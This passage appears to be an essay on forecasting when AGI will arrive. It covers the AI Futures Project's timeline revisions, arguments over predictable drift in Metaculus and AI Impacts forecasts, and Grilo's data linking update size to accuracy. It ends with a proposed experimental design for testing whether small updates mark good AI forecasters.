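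Kokotajlo became more confident when three methods of extrapolation gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than similar dates from three independent forecasters. The group has also clarified that its forecasts for each milestone now assume that only technical limits slow AI down. The new dates therefore can't be compared directly with forecasts that allow for regulation.

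### Was the news a surprise?

In November 2026 the group moved its date earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from the same month, cites the update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This time the group was responding to evidence, a METR report from inside Anthropic that led many people to reconsider their timelines.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks many of them came late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. He gives a slightly less than 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

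His question suggests a way to test a revision before the outcome is known. A forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double. To be consistent, someone who goes from 30% to 60% after the METR report must have thought it at most 50% likely that the report would turn out as it did. If she had been 90% sure of it, she should have moved no higher than 33%. If she says the report only confirmed what she expected, yet doubles her probability, either her earlier probability was too low or her new one is too high.

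### Does steady drift show that forecasters are slow?

The median dates in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier in every round, and the Metaculus dates have also moved much earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky has taken this kind of drift as a sign of poor reasoning. In a public Facebook post, he complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. He argued that a good reasoner's beliefs should follow a random walk.

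Gregory Lewis replied in 2022 that such drift can be rational. One of his examples is a probability that falls as a deadline approaches, but this does not justify the drift in AI dates, because time passing without AGI should make the dates later. His argument about skewed quantities applies better. A forecast of a date usually has a long tail of late possibilities, and ordinary news can shorten that tail a little at a time, while an occasional setback lengthens it greatly.

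Neither argument applies directly to the median dates that Metaculus and AI Impacts report. The rule that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it holds for probabilities and mean dates, but not for medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI will come in 2030 and a 60% chance that it will come in 2060, and will learn next year which is right. Her median is 2060. Next year it will be 2030 or 2060, with an average of 2048, so she can expect it to fall by 12 years even if she has made no mistake. Her probability of AGI by 2040 is 40% now and will be 100% or 0% next year, with an average of 40%. Anyone looking for predictable drift should therefore follow the probability for a fixed year.

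The record so far is also short. If each round of the AI Impacts surveys had been equally likely to move the date either way, all three changes would have gone in the same direction one time in four. One reply to Lewis suggested that drift is weak evidence of slowness. If slow forecasters show drift twice as often as good ones, someone who thought slowness 50% likely should raise that to 67%. The writer admitted that the factor of two was a guess.

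Lewis also warned against judging people by whether the crowd later moves towards them. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and one forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and the crowd moves towards him on those nine. But his average Brier score is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180. Similarly, if others have moved closer to the dates given by people who expected AGI early, that does not show whether those people were right or merely overconfident.

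An organiser could turn Yudkowsky's suggestion into a test by asking panellists for their probability of AGI by 2040 and the probability they expect, on average, to give for it a year from now. The two answers should be equal.

### Whether small steps mark good AI forecasters

No known study has tested whether the tournament finding about small updates holds on AI questions alone. The closest data come from *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023), which compares questions rather than people. For each question, Grilo added up the squared changes in the community prediction during the second half of the question's life and compared the total with the prediction's Brier score.

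The crowd tended to be less accurate on questions where its forecast moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 across 1,374 questions of all kinds. The correlation was 0.28 for the 33 AI questions, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. On AI questions, excess movement (movement beyond the fall in uncertainty) had a correlation of 0.36 with the Brier score (p = 0.039). Of 17 measures, this was the only one with a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

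Grilo measured movement and accuracy on the same questions, where a surprise affects both, so these correlations do not show that large updates are a bad sign in a forecaster. The community prediction also doesn't reveal individual updates, since it can stay still while half the forecasters raise their estimates and half lower them.

Grilo's data also show how hard the AI questions were. The crowd's average Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better, was 0.46 on AI questions and 0.30 overall. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.50. Metaculus replied that its AI forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and that the claim that they were close to chance depended on a small subset of its questions.

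There is reason to expect the tournament finding to carry over to questions about AI. Forecasters who made small updates tended to keep doing so, and their small updates were mainly a sign of good first forecasts. People who start from base rates and read a question's rules closely should also be able to make good first forecasts about chip supplies or AI regulation. A good first forecast also matters more when a question stays open for years, because a bad one counts against the forecaster for longer.

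The case against treating small updates as a sign of good forecasting is stronger for questions about AI capabilities. Someone who dismisses every surprising advance also makes small updates, and many panels have underestimated progress. Since benchmark results reveal a lot at once, the right update may be 40 percentage points in a day.

When timelines are long, it is hard to say what counts as a small revision. A rational forecaster's squared changes add up, on average, to her initial uncertainty, which is the probability she gives an event multiplied by the probability she gives to its not happening. The LEAP experts' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Spread evenly over 24 years, that gives a typical change of 10 percentage points a year. Someone who gives a 50% chance to an event within two and a half years should typically move by about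 16 points a quarter. The AI Futures Project's frequent large revisions are therefore not suspicious in themselves, because its dates are close. Ranking its members against LEAP's experts by the size of their updates would mostly measure how soon each group expects AGI.

There are also very few updates to measure. By May 2026, LEAP panellists had been able to revise their answers to only one question, whereas the tournament study's main analysis required at least ten.

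### A test that would settle it

The tournament study divided its questions at random, which would not work for AI because the same surprise affects both halves. Suppose one forecaster goes from 5% to 3% on every benchmark question and another goes from 30% to 50%. If progress is slow and every question resolves "no", their last forecasts score 0.002 and 0.50 (lower is better), so small updates look like a sign of skill. If progress is fast and every question resolves "yes", the scores are 1.88 and 0.50, and small updates look like a sign of incompetence. In either case, both halves of a random division would give the same misleading answer.

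1. Ask several hundred people the same AI questions repeatedly, on fixed dates and after major releases, until most of them have revised at least ten forecasts in each half of the test.
2. Before anyone forecasts, group the questions by underlying cause, such as model capabilities, chips and power, company revenue, regulation, employment and public opinion. Keep each group whole. Six groups can be divided into two sets of three in ten ways.
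3. Measure the size of each person's updates on one set, compared with the panel's average on the same questions. Score her accuracy on the other set once every deadline has passed. Then swap the sets, and repeat this for each division.
4. Record whether each person's first forecasts tend to be higher or lower than the panel's, and compare people with the same tendency. Otherwise small updates may only identify those who expect little to change.
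5. Enter a trend line as an extra forecaster and refit it whenever new data arrive. If the people who make small updates cannot beat it, the organiser has little reason to seek them out.

The finding that small updates predict accuracy carries over to AI forecasts if it holds both where AI progressed faster than the panel expected and where it progressed more slowly. If it holds only where little changed, small updates simply identify people who bet on the status quo.

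Adding panellists would not make up for having too few outcomes that surprised the panel. With 264 people, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of only about 0.05, but that figure treats the outcomes as fixed, and everyone is forecasting the same few outcomes. The test therefore needs several years of questions, including at least one year in which AI progress is slower than the panel expected.
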